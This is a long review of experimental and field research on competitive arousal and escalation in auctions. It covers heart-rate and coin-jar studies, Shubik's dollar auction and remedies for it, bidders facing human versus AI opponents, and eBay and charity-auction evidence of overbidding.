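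Impatience is another possible explanation. *Going, going, gone* (Bennett, Mullard and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Katok and Kwasnica in which the price dropped every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. The slowest auctions could last ten minutes and the fastest only 20 seconds. Prices were higher in the slow auctions, perhaps because people paid extra to finish sooner.

Bennett and colleagues removed that temptation by limiting every auction to five seconds. Their 66 students bid in groups of three, with imaginary money, for stock to fill a warehouse. The price fell either in ten visible jumps or almost continuously. Winning bids averaged about $55 in both cases.

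This is weak evidence about arousal either way. Bennett and colleagues did not measure arousal, and because both versions had the same deadline, there is little reason to think that one was more exciting than the other. Some students did say afterwards that the competition had excited them.

It isn't clear that they overbid either. Bennett and colleagues treat $50 as the best price because each student had $250 to spend and needed five lots to fill the warehouse. But each round offered only 12 lots to three bidders who wanted 15 between them. They had $750 in total and no real use for leftover money, so they could have paid $62.50 a lot, and ordinary scarcity is enough to explain a price of $55.

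In a popular article that the University of Newcastle republished, Bennett wrote that people made reasonable bids at first but later drained their budgets just to win. The paper reports no change in winning prices from the first round to the last.

First-price sealed auctions give another reason to doubt that arousal always raises bids. *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions* (Teubner, Adam and Riordan, 2015) compared human and computer opponents in these auctions. According to Bennett and colleagues, people were less aroused and bid less against computers, but among those who faced humans, higher arousal went with lower bids.

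Low bids are riskier in this format, so the result also fits the idea that arousal increases the appetite for risk. But bidding low could instead cause the arousal, since someone who has just made a bid that may lose has good reason to feel nervous.

### Arousal from outside the auction

Researchers can assign time pressure and opponents at random, but they could not do the same with heart rates in the auctions above. People whose hearts race may differ from others in ways that also affect their bids. Adam, Ku and Lux avoided this problem in their coin-jar auctions by raising some participants' arousal before the bidding started.

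| How the researchers raised arousal | People recruited | People analysed | Value of jar | Average bid, high arousal | Average bid, low arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed symbol-matching contest with energetic music | 144 | 118 | €2.37 and €11.85 | 0.26 standard deviations above the mean | 0.26 standard deviations below the mean |
| Choosing to write an essay against one's own opinion | 150 | 145 | €2.37 | €1.98 | €1.62 |
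| Vivid pictures and energetic music, online | 369 | 235 | £0.82 | £0.90 | £0.81 |

The researchers used chest sensors to confirm that the symbol-matching contest was more arousing than the easier task. An index of sympathetic activity, calculated from the intervals between heartbeats, averaged 3.52 in the high-arousal group and 2.80 in the other group. They left out 26 students because electrodes came off or the signal was too noisy.

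The difference in bids was clear (p = .001), but the difference in final prices was only marginally significant (p = .07), partly because each group of three bidders produced only one winning price, which left far fewer observations to compare. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what sellers earn than about how people bid.

The researchers report in an endnote that although the contest raised both arousal and bids, measured arousal did not statistically account for the higher bids. They suggest that their arousal index may vary too much from person to person. The contest could also have affected people in other ways. It was harder as well as more exciting, and a tired person may estimate the coins less carefully.

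The essay experiment is more convincing on that point because both groups did the same work. All the students wrote an essay against their own opinion on introducing university tuition fees of €750 a semester. The researchers told some students to write it and asked the others to do it as a favour, stressing that they could refuse. Earlier research had found that people become aroused when they feel they have chosen to contradict their own beliefs.

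Those who felt they had a choice bid 22% more. Their winning bids averaged €2.75 for a jar worth €2.37, a small overbid of €0.38, whereas winners in the other group lost about one cent. The researchers did not measure arousal in this experiment, so they relied on the earlier findings. Five students, all in the group with a choice, refused to write the essay, which may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

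The online experiment is the weakest of the three. Participants in England looked at pictures for 90 seconds. One group saw images such as a shark and a roller coaster, and the other saw images such as pebbles and stationery. Each participant then bid against two fictitious opponents. The more aroused group bid nine pence more on average, but bids varied enough that the difference could be due to chance.

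The effect became statistically significant (p = .032) after the researchers adjusted for happiness, which the exciting pictures had also lowered. They excluded 108 people who failed attention checks and another 26 whose bids were unusually high. Excluding the highest bids is a common way to limit the influence of odd responses, but it's a concern in a study of overbidding because it may remove the behavior being studied.

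This experiment was mainly meant to test whether people notice the influence. Nobody mentioned their emotions or the picture task when explaining their bids, and both groups rated the task's influence at just over 2 out of 7. Adam, Ku and Lux conclude that bidders are unaware of the influence. But if the effect was only a few pence, people who reported very little influence were nearly right.

The essay and the symbol contest still provide better evidence that arousal raises bids than any comparison of clocks. Neither shows that arousal from a live contest raises bids, since these bidders could not watch or respond to one another. The Karlsruhe auctions had a live contest but did not vary arousal separately. The case that a live contest increases arousal, which then raises bids, depends on combining the two kinds of experiment.

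### Audiences

Audiences are also a cause of arousal in the competitive arousal model, but Adam and his co-authors mostly isolated their bidders. The students sat at separate computers, and those in the fast and slow auctions wore earmuffs. Nicknames and avatars made some students more visible, but only to rival bidders.

Most research on being watched concerns social facilitation, the tendency to do better at simple, well-practised tasks and worse at difficult ones when others are present. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens whatever response comes most easily. Ku's prediction about practised bidders is based on the same idea.

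Charles Bond and Linda Titus pooled 241 studies in 1983 and found that the presence of others usually had small effects, explaining at most about 3% of the variation in performance. It raised bodily arousal only when people were doing something complex. Deciding how much to bid may well be complex enough, but these studies measured speed and accuracy, which can change without people becoming more willing to take risks.

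The presence of peers can increase risk-taking, at least among young people. In 2005, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game in which going further earned more points but risked a crash. People took more risks with two others their own age present than alone. The effect was stronger among teenagers and 18- to 22-year-olds than among adults aged 24 and over.

An audience can also make people more careful. In *Risky Choice in the Limelight* (2016), Guido Baltussen, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder gave people choices modelled on the television game show *Deal or No Deal*. Those who chose in front of an audience took fewer risks than those who chose anonymously. One possible reason is that losing a gamble in public is embarrassing.

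Research on escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action after already investing in it, suggests that the effect of observers depends on what they will judge. In 1979, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw asked business students to play administrators whose earlier investment had gone badly. Students whose roles gave them insecure jobs and a board that had resisted their policy committed the most to it. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less when they expected others to judge how they had made the decision, regardless of its outcome.

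A board may therefore encourage escalation by treating a change of course as an admission of error, and may prevent it by asking for reasons. However, both experiments used imaginary investments, and neither involved a rival.

None of these studies compared adults competing for substantial sums of their own money with and without spectators. The experimental evidence that audiences increase risk-taking is therefore much weaker than the evidence for time pressure or human opponents. On present evidence, a crowd could make bidders bolder, make them more cautious, or have no effect.

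### Small stakes and student bidders

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of what raises bids under controlled conditions, but they can't show how large the effect would be when more is at stake. In the 2015 experiment with heart monitors, a winner could lose about €5 in a single auction, out of the €15 that the researchers provided.

People may gamble more freely with money someone has just given them, a tendency economists call the house money effect. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* reports less overbidding when bidders could learn and lose their own money.

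When Adam, Ku and Lux raised the stakes by making the jar five times as valuable, they found no clear change in how much arousal increased bids. The increase in the winning price fell from 19% to 8% of the jar's value, but the comparison was too imprecise to establish a trend. Even the more valuable jar was worth less than €12, so the experiment provides little evidence about purchases as large as a house or a company.

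Real money may matter less than expected, since a review by Camerer and Hogarth, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that payment tends to make results in auctions and risky choices less variable without changing the average much. Very large sums could also be arousing in themselves, so laboratory experiments might understate the effect as easily as exaggerate it.

The results may also not apply to other kinds of bidders. The students in both Karlsruhe experiments from 2015 were about 22 on average, and Gardner and Steinberg found that the presence of others influences risk-taking more at that age than later. Most were men with some training in economics. Experienced buyers may have learned to stop in time, or they may have succeeded by continuing to bid, and we can't tell from a sample of students which is more common.

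The experiments by Adam and his co-authors in 2015 and 2019 compared bids between groups, and they also did not compare bids with limits that people had set while calm. A higher average in the aroused group shows that arousal changed what people offered, but not that anyone bid above their own limit or later wished they had bid less.

Time is perhaps the biggest difference between these auctions and most important decisions. The fast auctions in Karlsruhe ended in less than half a minute, and participants in the jar experiments bid soon after the arousing task. A company deciding whether to raise an offer may have weeks, during which people sleep, talk to advisers and calm down. For arousal to affect that decision, it would have to return whenever people discussed the rival, or lead someone to make a commitment that was hard to withdraw after calming down.

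## Dollar auction experiments and attempts to prevent escalation

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described the dollar auction, in which people bid for a known sum of money. The highest bidder wins it, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. A bidder who calms down in time can avoid a loss in an ordinary auction by dropping out, but the second-highest bidder in a dollar auction has to pay even after dropping out.

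### How the trap works

Suppose Carla and David are bidding for $10, and each new bid is $1 above the last. Carla has bid $9 when David bids $10. If she stops, she loses $9. If she bids $11 and he gives up, she loses only $1, so bidding again looks sensible. David then loses $10 if he stops, or $2 if he wins at $12. The bidders face the same choice at every later price. Someone who has bid $99 can still hope to cut the loss to $91 by winning at $101.

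Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, describes two turning points in the dollar auction. Once the leading bid passes half the prize's value, the top two bids together exceed that value and the auctioneer makes a profit. Once the leading bid reaches the prize's full value, no later bid can earn a profit, and the bidders are only trying to limit their losses or beat each other.

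Costanza also writes the choice as a formula. Let V be the prize, B₁ the bidder's current bid, B₂ the new bid she is considering, and p the chance that her rival will then give up. Raising is worthwhile when

pV − B₂ > −B₁, or p > (B₂ − B₁)/V.

Carla would be adding $2 to her own bid for a $10 prize, so she needs a 20% chance that David will give up. She would need the same 20% even at $99, because she can't recover what she has already bid. Smaller steps make it easier to continue. If bids rose by 10 cents at a time, she would need only a 2% chance.

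Two calm bidders can therefore end up paying more than the prize is worth. If each gives up 20% of the time when behind, neither can do better by changing strategy. Starting from a bid of $1, the winning bid would average $5 but exceed $10 in about 11% of auctions, and the auctioneer would collect $9 on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that no equilibrium of the game brings in more than the prize on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. One ruinous auction is thus weak evidence that anybody lost their judgment. If most auctions ended above the prize, that would be harder to explain by calm bidding.

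### Parties and classrooms

Shubik's own evidence came from parties. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that the two bidders often paid a total of between three and five dollars for one dollar. He recommended a large crowd in high spirits, where nobody would start calculating until at least two people had bid. These conditions help the game work, but they make his results a poor guide to what people do when they are sober and understand the rules.

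The psychologist Allan Teger ran many versions of the dollar auction in classrooms and laboratories. *Too Much Invested to Quit* (Teger, 1980) covers topics from team bidding to the bidders' physiology. In Teger's account, quoted by Costanza, people started bidding for many different reasons, but their reasons became more alike as the price approached a dollar. They then wanted to prove themselves the best, avoid the shame of quitting, punish the other bidder or get their money back. Many thought the other bidder must be crazy to continue, without noticing that they were both in the same position.

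These answers mix the desire to win with spite and ordinary attempts to limit losses, so they aren't evidence of arousal in particular. They do suggest that people's goals changed during the auction, as the competitive arousal account requires.

Expertise did little to prevent escalation. The people who bid more than a dollar in Teger's auctions included department chairmen and game theory experts. Personality affected how people played but had little effect on how the auction ended.

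Only classes of military cadets stood out. Their audiences cheered bidders past the dollar mark and suggested further bids. These classes also asked for more auctions, and bidding passed a dollar two or three times in a row. The bidding within each auction otherwise resembled that of other groups. Nobody assigned the cheering at random, so it may only reflect what cadets enjoy.

The most famous case is J. Keith Murnighan's sale of a $20 bill to a class of about 70 executives. As Ku recounts it, two bidders remained at $18. One bid $19, the other bid $20, and after some hesitation the first bid $21. The price eventually reached $2,000, and the loser's last bid was $1,950. The winner later said they had gone well past a self-imposed limit because "my ego took over". The loser said they had been too stressed to think clearly.

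Murnighan had gradually increased the step between bids from $1 to $50. By the end, the bidder who was behind had to raise their bid by $100 for a chance at $20. Even if the rival had been certain to give up, that bidder would have lost $80 more than by stopping. The reasoning that keeps Carla and David bidding can't explain those bids. Either the two executives cared far more about winning than about the money, or they didn't expect to pay.

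Hafenbrädl and Woike raise the second possibility. The bidders did not have to pay the full amount and may have guessed this at the time, although they later insisted that they had taken the auction seriously. The class had already seen a first $20 bill sell for $54, but this did not prevent the bidding from going even higher in the second auction.

### Students and executives under controlled conditions

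Hafenbrädl and Woike wanted to know whether people would escalate without a crowd, a charismatic auctioneer or any doubt about payment. They use the term "competitive escalation" for cases in which people commit more and more to a losing course while trying to beat a competitor. Their examples include patent races, election campaigns and takeover battles such as the one for the medical-device maker Guidant. They report three experiments with a stated total of 1,229 participants, although the samples they describe add up to 1,335.

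The first experiment began with 56 students at two Swiss universities, who bid anonymously in groups of four for CHF 10, worth about $10.50 at the time. They sat at separate computers and answered questions about the rules before starting. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least CHF 0.25, and a timer ended the auction when nobody bid. The students could lose nearly all of their earnings from the 90-minute session, which averaged about CHF 38.

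Seven groups played the dollar auction first, and in six of them the highest bid passed the CHF 10 prize. On average, the winners paid CHF 14.64 and the runners-up CHF 13.89, a total of more than CHF 28. Two calm bidders following the strategy described above, but raising by CHF 0.25, would bid past the prize about 13% of the time. Four bidders could behave somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

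The other seven groups first played an ordinary ascending auction for the same prize, in which only the winner paid. Their highest bids averaged CHF 9.46, and nobody overbid by more than CHF 0.50. The joy of winning may raise bids somewhat, but in the ordinary auction its effect was far too small to explain the sums people paid in the dollar auction.

Hafenbrädl and Woike then ran the dollar auction with executives on a part-time MBA course, most of whom had more than ten years of professional experience. Bidding went above CHF 10 in four of the seven groups, and the highest bids averaged CHF 15.32. The difference from the students was not statistically significant. With only seven groups on each side, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but it gives no sign that business experience helps prevent escalation.

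### Which remedies reduced escalation

Hafenbrädl and Woike tested several remedies on the students and executives, and then on Americans they recruited online. The online participants bid for 50 cents against a computer and started with a $1.20 bonus that they could lose. The researchers told them that the computer imitated earlier players. The computer kept bidding until the price reached $1.10.

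| Remedy | Participants | Average highest bid without it | Average highest bid with it | Clear reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the dollar auction once before | Students | CHF 14.64 | CHF 5.39 | Yes |
| Playing the dollar auction once before | Executives | CHF 15.32 | CHF 8.14 | Yes |
| Playing the dollar auction before a similar game | Online, third experiment | 60.7 cents | 43.5 cents | Yes |
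| Seeing how much earlier players had lost | Students | CHF 14.64 | CHF 7.11 | Yes |
| Seeing how much earlier players had lost | Online, third experiment | 42.2 cents | 34.0 cents | Yes |
| Setting a non-binding limit | Students | CHF 14.64 | CHF 29.93 | No |
| Setting a non-binding limit | Online, second experiment | 64.6 cents | 55.5 cents | No |
| Setting a non-binding limit | Online, third experiment | 42.2 cents | 43.0 cents | No |
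| Imagining how the auction might unfold | Online, second experiment | 64.6 cents | 63.3 cents | No |
| Imagining the moment when the price reaches the prize | Online, second experiment | 64.6 cents | 59.6 cents | No |
| Playing an ordinary auction first | Students | CHF 14.64 | CHF 16.33 | No |
| Playing an ordinary auction first | Online, third experiment | 42.2 cents | 54.4 cents | No, bids rose |

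Playing the game was the most effective lesson, but it cost participants money. On the second attempt, only one of the seven student groups bid past CHF 10, compared with three of the seven executive groups. Some people may also have held back because they had less money left to lose, so in the third experiment the researchers topped up everyone's bonus before the second game.

That second game was a version of chicken. Both players' bids rose automatically by five cents every five seconds, and whoever stayed in longer won 50 cents. People who had already played the dollar auction quit sooner, so they had learned something that applied beyond the auction itself.

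Learning from other people's losses cost students less than learning from their own. Before bidding, 28 students saw a table of what the first seven groups had paid and answered questions to show that they had read it. Bidding then passed CHF 10 in only one of their seven groups, and the winners made an average profit of CHF 2.89. About as many students bid as without the warning, but they stopped earlier.

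The effect was smaller online, where the warning reduced the share of people who bid more than the prize from 26% to 18%. The share who outlasted the computer was 8% with the warning and 11% without it. Hafenbrädl and Woike report that people who received the warning tended either to stop by about 50 cents or to keep bidding to $1.10, and almost nobody stopped in between. They suggest that the warning may work better for people who can accept a loss than for those determined to stay in until the end.

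Setting limits in advance did not help prevent escalation. The researchers asked 28 students to imagine the auction and write down the most they would bid. Each student's limit stayed on the screen and turned red, with a warning, if the student exceeded it. Eleven students still exceeded their limits, and bidding passed CHF 10 in five of the seven groups. The auctions reached CHF 29.93 on average, but this figure was inflated by one that reached CHF 111. Without that auction, the average was CHF 16.42, which was still no lower than in auctions without limits.

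The students' comparison is rough because the groups with limits took part separately from those without. The third experiment, which randomly assigned 1,001 people, is more convincing. There, 61% of those who set a limit exceeded it. The data rule out an average reduction of five cents (a tenth of the prize) or more, but not a smaller one.

Keeping to the limit would not always have prevented a loss either. Of the 28 students, 24 chose a limit of CHF 10 or less. A bidder who stops at exactly CHF 10 breaks even by winning at that price but can lose almost CHF 10 by coming second. Staying within the prize's value also gave little protection online. In the third experiment, only a quarter of those who received no help bid more than 50 cents, yet 95% lost money.

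Hafenbrädl and Woike also tested whether people escalate in the dollar auction only because they don't foresee the critical moment. They asked some participants what they would do if they had bid 48 cents and the opponent then bid 50. These participants escalated about as much as the others. The second experiment had only about 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but foreseeing the problem clearly didn't keep most of them from escalating.

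### Why limits may have failed

Setting a budget in advance does reduce escalation of commitment when nobody is competing. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the difference from competitive escalation to a hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people fail to foresee how arousal will change what they want. The economist George Loewenstein developed the idea to explain behaviour under hunger, pain and other bodily states. For example, someone may write a sensible shopping list after eating and then ignore it when shopping hungry.

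On this account, people set their limits while calm and don't expect to care much about beating the other bidder. Once the bidding excites them, winning matters more to them than money, and the limit no longer feels like their own. Setting a limit might even make matters worse by making the auction feel safe enough to enter.

Some participants described something like this. One wrote, "I bid more than I thought I would because I got caught up." Another wanted to make the computer lose money after it had pushed the price past 50 cents, which suggests that people can feel spite even towards software. But others said they kept bidding to reduce their losses, and one person can easily have several of these motives.

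People who reported more excitement, enthusiasm and similar feelings during the auction bid more. Hafenbrädl and Woike take this as support for their account, but they asked about feelings only after the auction and did not measure heart rate or skin conductance. People who kept bidding longer had more time to become excited, so the high bids could have caused the feelings.

Much of the evidence fits an explanation that relies less on emotion. Whether it makes sense to raise a bid depends on how likely the rival is to give up. People who play the game or see what earlier players lost learn that rivals usually continue, while people who only set a limit or imagine the auction get no information about rivals.

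Playing an ordinary auction first may even mislead people about what to expect in a dollar auction. In the third experiment, some people first played an ordinary auction against a computer that stopped bidding at 46 cents, and others played against one that stopped at 50 cents. In the later dollar auction, the first group bid 59.9 cents on average and the second group bid 48.8 cents. The first group may have expected their next opponent to stop early too.

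This explanation accounts less well for the broken limits. A rival's continued bidding is a reason to stop sooner than planned, but most people who set limits online bid past them. When they chose a limit, they may not have realised how tempting it would be to bid once more and recover part of the loss. Or they may have become excited. To distinguish between these two possibilities, researchers could let people set limits and then raise the arousal of half of them before the bidding, as Adam, Ku and Lux did with coin jars.

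Hafenbrädl and Woike did not test binding limits, where the software refuses any bid above an amount the bidder has chosen. They therefore could not observe whether people would choose to have such a limit or how low they would set it. If calm people fail to foresee their own excitement, many would turn the limit down as unnecessary.

Hafenbrädl and Woike compare the problem to that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. IESE Insight's *How Not to Lose Your Head in a Bidding War*, a summary for executives, adds that he did so because Circe had warned him, and advises managers who have never been in such a contest to consult people who have. The experiments support warnings more than binding commitments, because they included a warning but no such commitment.

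### Training, taxes and other changes to the game

In *Debiasing competitive irrationality* (2012), Graf, König and colleagues studied managers' tendency to give up profit just to do better than a competitor. According to Hafenbrädl and Woike, Graf and colleagues tested five remedies. Without a remedy, 31% of participants chose the option that sacrificed profit. The most successful remedy, training in biases, cut this to 23%. Participants in the training read passages about emotions and comparisons with others from Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan's 2008 article advising executives about competitive arousal.

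The improvement was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. The task also involved a single choice on paper, without escalating bids, so the remedy may not work in a contest where the opponent keeps responding.

Costanza proposed taxing each bid to prevent escalation. Suppose someone has bid 95 cents for a dollar and is thinking of bidding $1.05. Without a tax, a 10% chance of winning is enough to make the raise look worthwhile. With a tax of 86%, the new bid costs about $1.95, so even a certain win would leave the bidder about 95 cents down, the same as stopping.

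He reported that such a tax quickly ended bidding in his classes at any price, but he gave no figures. The method also requires someone with authority over both bidders. As Costanza pointed out, an auctioneer with that much power could simply end the game, and governments in an arms race have no such authority above them. He suggested that an audience could also help stop the bidding by disapproving of further bids, the reverse of what the cadets did. If the audience pressures only one side, however, that side may decide that the prize is worth even more.

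Conversable Economist suggests that the two bidders could also agree to stop and share the prize, perhaps backed by a threat to bid the full dollar at once if either breaks the agreement. Ødegaard and Zheng found equilibria with three bidders in which the one in third place keeps outbidding the two leaders, and all three can expect to keep some of the gain. This result assumes perfectly rational players, however, and Teger's auctions usually narrowed to two bidders.

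Another option is to let the loser pay nothing, as in an ordinary auction. In an online experiment, participants made an average profit of 0.6 cents in the ordinary auction and lost an average of 36.5 cents in the dollar auction. Their highest bids differed much less, at 37.7 cents in the ordinary auction and 42.2 cents in the dollar auction, and chance could explain the difference. Much of the loss therefore came from the payment rule rather than wilder bidding. However, the computer opponents stopped much earlier in the ordinary auction, which makes the two sets of bids hard to compare.

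Real contests usually fall somewhere between the two. A company that loses a takeover battle doesn't pay its final offer, but it has spent money on lawyers and research and perhaps damaged its reputation. Hafenbrädl and Woike acknowledge that they made the loser pay the whole bid so that participants would notice the cost. Their experiments show that people escalate when dropping out is very expensive, but provide weaker evidence about contests in which it is cheap.

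### Human and machine opponents

Contest organizers also decide what to tell people about their opponents. Ferraz and Houf ran a form of dollar auction with 1,395 people in the UK and found that mentioning a human opponent raised prices. They varied what they told participants about the opponent separately from whom they actually faced.

Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points, and both players paid their final bids. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far, even if that player already held the highest bid. Only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by letting ten seconds pass.

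Each participant faced another participant, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play optimally. The researchers truthfully told some participants which type they faced, others that it was one of two equally likely types, and the rest only that they had "an opponent". Since the same type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, the researchers could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent's play.

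Among people who had no information and faced a human, the median price was 56.2 points. Mentioning a human as the certain or possible opponent raised it by 6.7 points, while mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. This 15.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002). Describing the opponent just as "an AI", or as an AI trained to imitate humans, had no detectable effect. People were therefore responding to the idea of a machine that would play well, rather than to machines in general.

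Most pairs did not escalate wildly. The typical pair's average closing price was 50 points, and only 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. Rounds would also close at 50 points on average if both players used the calm strategy for these bid steps and this prize, which is to give up 10% of the time when behind. The match may be a coincidence, because players using that strategy never raise their own leading bids, and the participants did this constantly.

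Raises made while already ahead accounted for 54% of what the typical participant added to the price. Loss-cutting can't explain these raises, because a player who is ahead has no loss to recover by raising again. The descriptions changed how often people raised while ahead, but did not clearly change how often they raised when behind, which is the decision central to Shubik's trap.

Ferraz and Houf suggest that the possibility of a human opponent may prompt a competitive motive, and that continuing against an optimising machine may look futile. They can't confirm either idea, and how the opponent was described did not change how quickly people responded. A fast reply from the opponent did not make people more likely to continue, unlike the quick counterbids in the experiments by Häubl and colleagues.

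Belief in a human opponent may not be necessary. After the last round, 61.4% of the people who were correctly told they faced a human guessed that their opponent had been an AI. But the researchers asked only at the end, so these people may have believed the description at first and changed their minds during the game.

How the AIs actually played also affected the results. Facing either AI lowered the median price by 9.3 points compared with facing a person, but both players finished with a profit in only 5.1% of human-AI pairs, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning at a low price. The AIs seldom did this because they had learned from human games in which it was rare. AIs built to cooperate might do better than people.

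The stakes were low, and the payment rule may have encouraged gambling. A prize of 100 points was worth 20 pence, and anyone who finished below zero received no bonus, so a player who was far behind could keep bidding without risking any more money. Everyone played under the same rule, so it doesn't readily explain the difference in escalation between the descriptions, but it makes the overall level of escalation a poor guide to what people do with their own money.

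The researchers also assigned descriptions to whole sessions rather than to individuals, and ran the sessions over about six weeks, so participants in different sessions may have differed in other ways. Repeating the experiment with descriptions randomised within each session and heart rates recorded would show whether the effect replicates and whether arousal is involved.

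## Evidence from real auctions

In the summer of 1999 Chicago displayed decorated fibreglass cows on its streets, and auctioneers then sold them for charity. The 75 cows in the online sale fetched $18,051 on average, against an average estimate of $3,217. At the live sale, 65 cows averaged $32,300 against an estimate of $4,081, and one went for $110,000. Ku gives these prices as an example of auction fever, and Ku and colleagues drew on the sales in the paper that proposed the competitive arousal model.

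### The Chicago cows

Deepak Malhotra and J. Keith Murnighan surveyed bidders because a price above the auctioneer's estimate doesn't show that anybody exceeded their own limit. They tested three explanations for why some bidders had gone past the limits they stated.

If bidders were calculating, they should have exceeded their stated limits only for strategic reasons, such as learning from other people's bids that a cow might be worth more than they had thought. If they were escalating their commitment, those who had spent longer in the auction should have been more likely to keep bidding once the price reached their limit. If they were competitively aroused, they should have exceeded their limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained.

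Ku reported considerable support for competitive arousal, some for escalation of commitment and little for calculation. Bidders were more likely to exceed their limits late in the auction and when few others were still bidding.

Part of that pattern would appear even if the bidders were completely calm. The price in an ascending auction starts low, so few people can reach their limits early, and most of their competitors have dropped out by the time the price is high. A fairer test would include only bidders whose limits the price had already reached, and compare those facing a crowd with those facing one rival. The experiment in which people with a preset limit faced either one or eight remaining contenders comes closer to this.

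The sales provide even less evidence about the effect of audiences. Prices were further above the estimates at the live sale, where people could watch one another bid, than online. But the auctioneers had put higher estimates on the cows in the live sale, and the two sales may have attracted different buyers. In summarizing the tests, Ku names only competition and time pressure as components of competitive arousal.

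The prices themselves can be explained without competitive arousal. The money went to charity, so someone who paid $32,000 may have thought of it as $12,000 for a cow and $20,000 as a donation. A company could have bid for the publicity. The bidders were presumably the people who liked the cows most, and they may have been willing to pay far more than an auctioneer would guess.

The estimates were probably just too low. In the essay experiment by Adam, Ku and Lux, arousal raised bids by 22%. If it also raised bids by 22% at the live sale in Chicago, the average price without it would have been about $26,500, still more than six times the estimate. The laboratory figure may not apply to the cow auction, but arousal would need a much stronger effect outside the laboratory to account for most of the gap.

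### Rewording an outbid email

Malhotra's 2010 paper on the desire to win contains three studies, two of them with bidders in real online auctions. The first linked the combination of head-to-head competition and time pressure to a stronger desire to win. Malhotra asked people about their motives while the auction was still running, so their answers didn't depend on what they remembered after winning or losing.

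However, nobody assigned bidders to those conditions. People still bidding against one rival shortly before the close have not given up, so they may have been more eager to win from the start.

The second study, a field experiment, dealt with part of this problem. Malhotra changed the email alerts that online bidders receive when they are outbid, so that some emphasised competitive motives and others did not. The competitive wording increased bidding only when rivalry and time pressure coincided.

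This is some of the best field evidence in the literature, because the experimenter manipulated the motive and the bidders were making real purchases. It suggests that reminding bidders of the contest has little effect when they have three days left and a dozen competitors. It also makes it less likely that the livelier email worked simply by getting more attention, since it should then have worked in quieter auctions too.

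But the emails did not change how much competition or time pressure bidders faced. Auctions in which both were high may also have differed in other ways, such as the popularity of the item. The result also concerns additional bids, which are not necessarily excessive. A person who values a camera at $200 and loses the lead at $120 has good reason to bid again, and a competitive email may only have prompted her to do so sooner.

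Only the third study, done in a laboratory, linked the desire to win to overbidding. The two studies of real auctions support a link from the conditions to the desire to win, and from that desire to more bidding, but they do not show that people bid too much.

### Auctions for things with a known price

Roman jurists debated whether an auction was void if the winner had succumbed to *calor licitantis*, or "bidder's heat". Like modern researchers, they rarely knew what an item was worth to the person bidding for it. One solution for researchers is to study auctions of items that anyone can buy elsewhere at a fixed price.

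Buyers know what a gift card is worth, as Chiou and Pate point out in their study of eBay auctions of cards for Best Buy, Wal-Mart and Home Depot. *Bidding fever in eBay auctions of Amazon.com gift certificates* (Jones, 2011) examined certificates that Amazon itself sold at face value. Adam and colleagues report that 41.1% of those auctions ended above face value.

Charity, poor estimates and the winner's curse can't explain this. A few buyers may have had practical reasons, such as a discount voucher that worked only on eBay. An overpayment of ten cents also counts the same as one of $10 in the 41.1% figure. Still, it is hard to see why so many calm and attentive people would pay more than $50 for $50 of credit.

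Lee and Malmendier (2007), in *The Bidder's Curse*, applied the same idea to ordinary goods. They followed eBay auctions of Cashflow 101, a board game about personal finance, from February to September 2004. Throughout, two retailers sold new copies on eBay for $129.95, and later $139.95. Bidders could see these offers in the same search results as the auctions.

Even so, 42% of the 167 auctions ended above the retailers' fixed price. The share rises to 73% after adding postage, which was usually higher in the auctions. The final price was more than $10 above the fixed price in 27% of auctions and more than $20 above it in 16%.

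The auctioned games were no better than the retailers' games. Some were used or lacked the bonus items, while the retailers had excellent ratings, delivered faster and accepted returns for six months. Lee and Malmendier also showed students descriptions from one retailer and two auctions, without prices. Half preferred the retailer's offer, 15% preferred one of the auctions, and the rest had no preference.

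The average auction price was $0.28 higher than the fixed price of $129.95, or $2.69 higher with postage. Someone who knew about the fixed price would have entered the auction only if she expected to pay less than that on average, though she might have had a sensible reason to bid above it, perhaps because she feared that the retailers would sell out before the auction ended.

To check that the board game was not a special case, Lee and Malmendier collected data on 1,926 more auctions in 2007, covering 103 products from perfume to exercise machines. About 48% ended above a fixed price on the site, and the average overpayment was 10%, or 4.5% when postage was included. This sample is less tightly controlled than the first because its fixed prices could change.

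### How a few overbidders set the price

Only 17% of Cashflow bidders ever bid above the fixed price, but 42% of the auctions ended above it because the highest bidder wins.

Suppose eight people join each auction, and each has a 17% chance of being an overbidder, someone willing to bid above the fixed price. If an auction has any overbidders, one of them wins. The winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so the final price exceeds the fixed price only if there are at least two overbidders.

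The chance that none of the eight bidders is an overbidder is 0.83⁸, or about 23%. The chance of exactly one is 8 × 0.17 × 0.83⁷, or about 37%. That leaves 41% of auctions with two or more, which is almost exactly the share Lee and Malmendier observed.

| Share of bidders who overbid | Auctions won by an overbidder | Auctions ending above the fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
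| 17% | 77% | 41% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% |

The number of bidders also makes a large difference. If 17% of people are overbidders, an auction with two bidders ends above the fixed price only 3% of the time, but one with 20 bidders does so 88% of the time. A popular sale can therefore produce very high prices even if competition has no effect on any bidder. This is another reason to be careful about attributing the prices of the Chicago cows to competitive arousal.

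This selection also makes winners a misleading sample. In this example, 77% of winners are overbidders, so someone who interviewed only winners might conclude that auctions drive most people to overpay. Malmendier and Szeidl (2020), in *Fishing for fools*, show theoretically that auctions and fixed-price markets both tend to amplify the effect of buyers' biases on prices.

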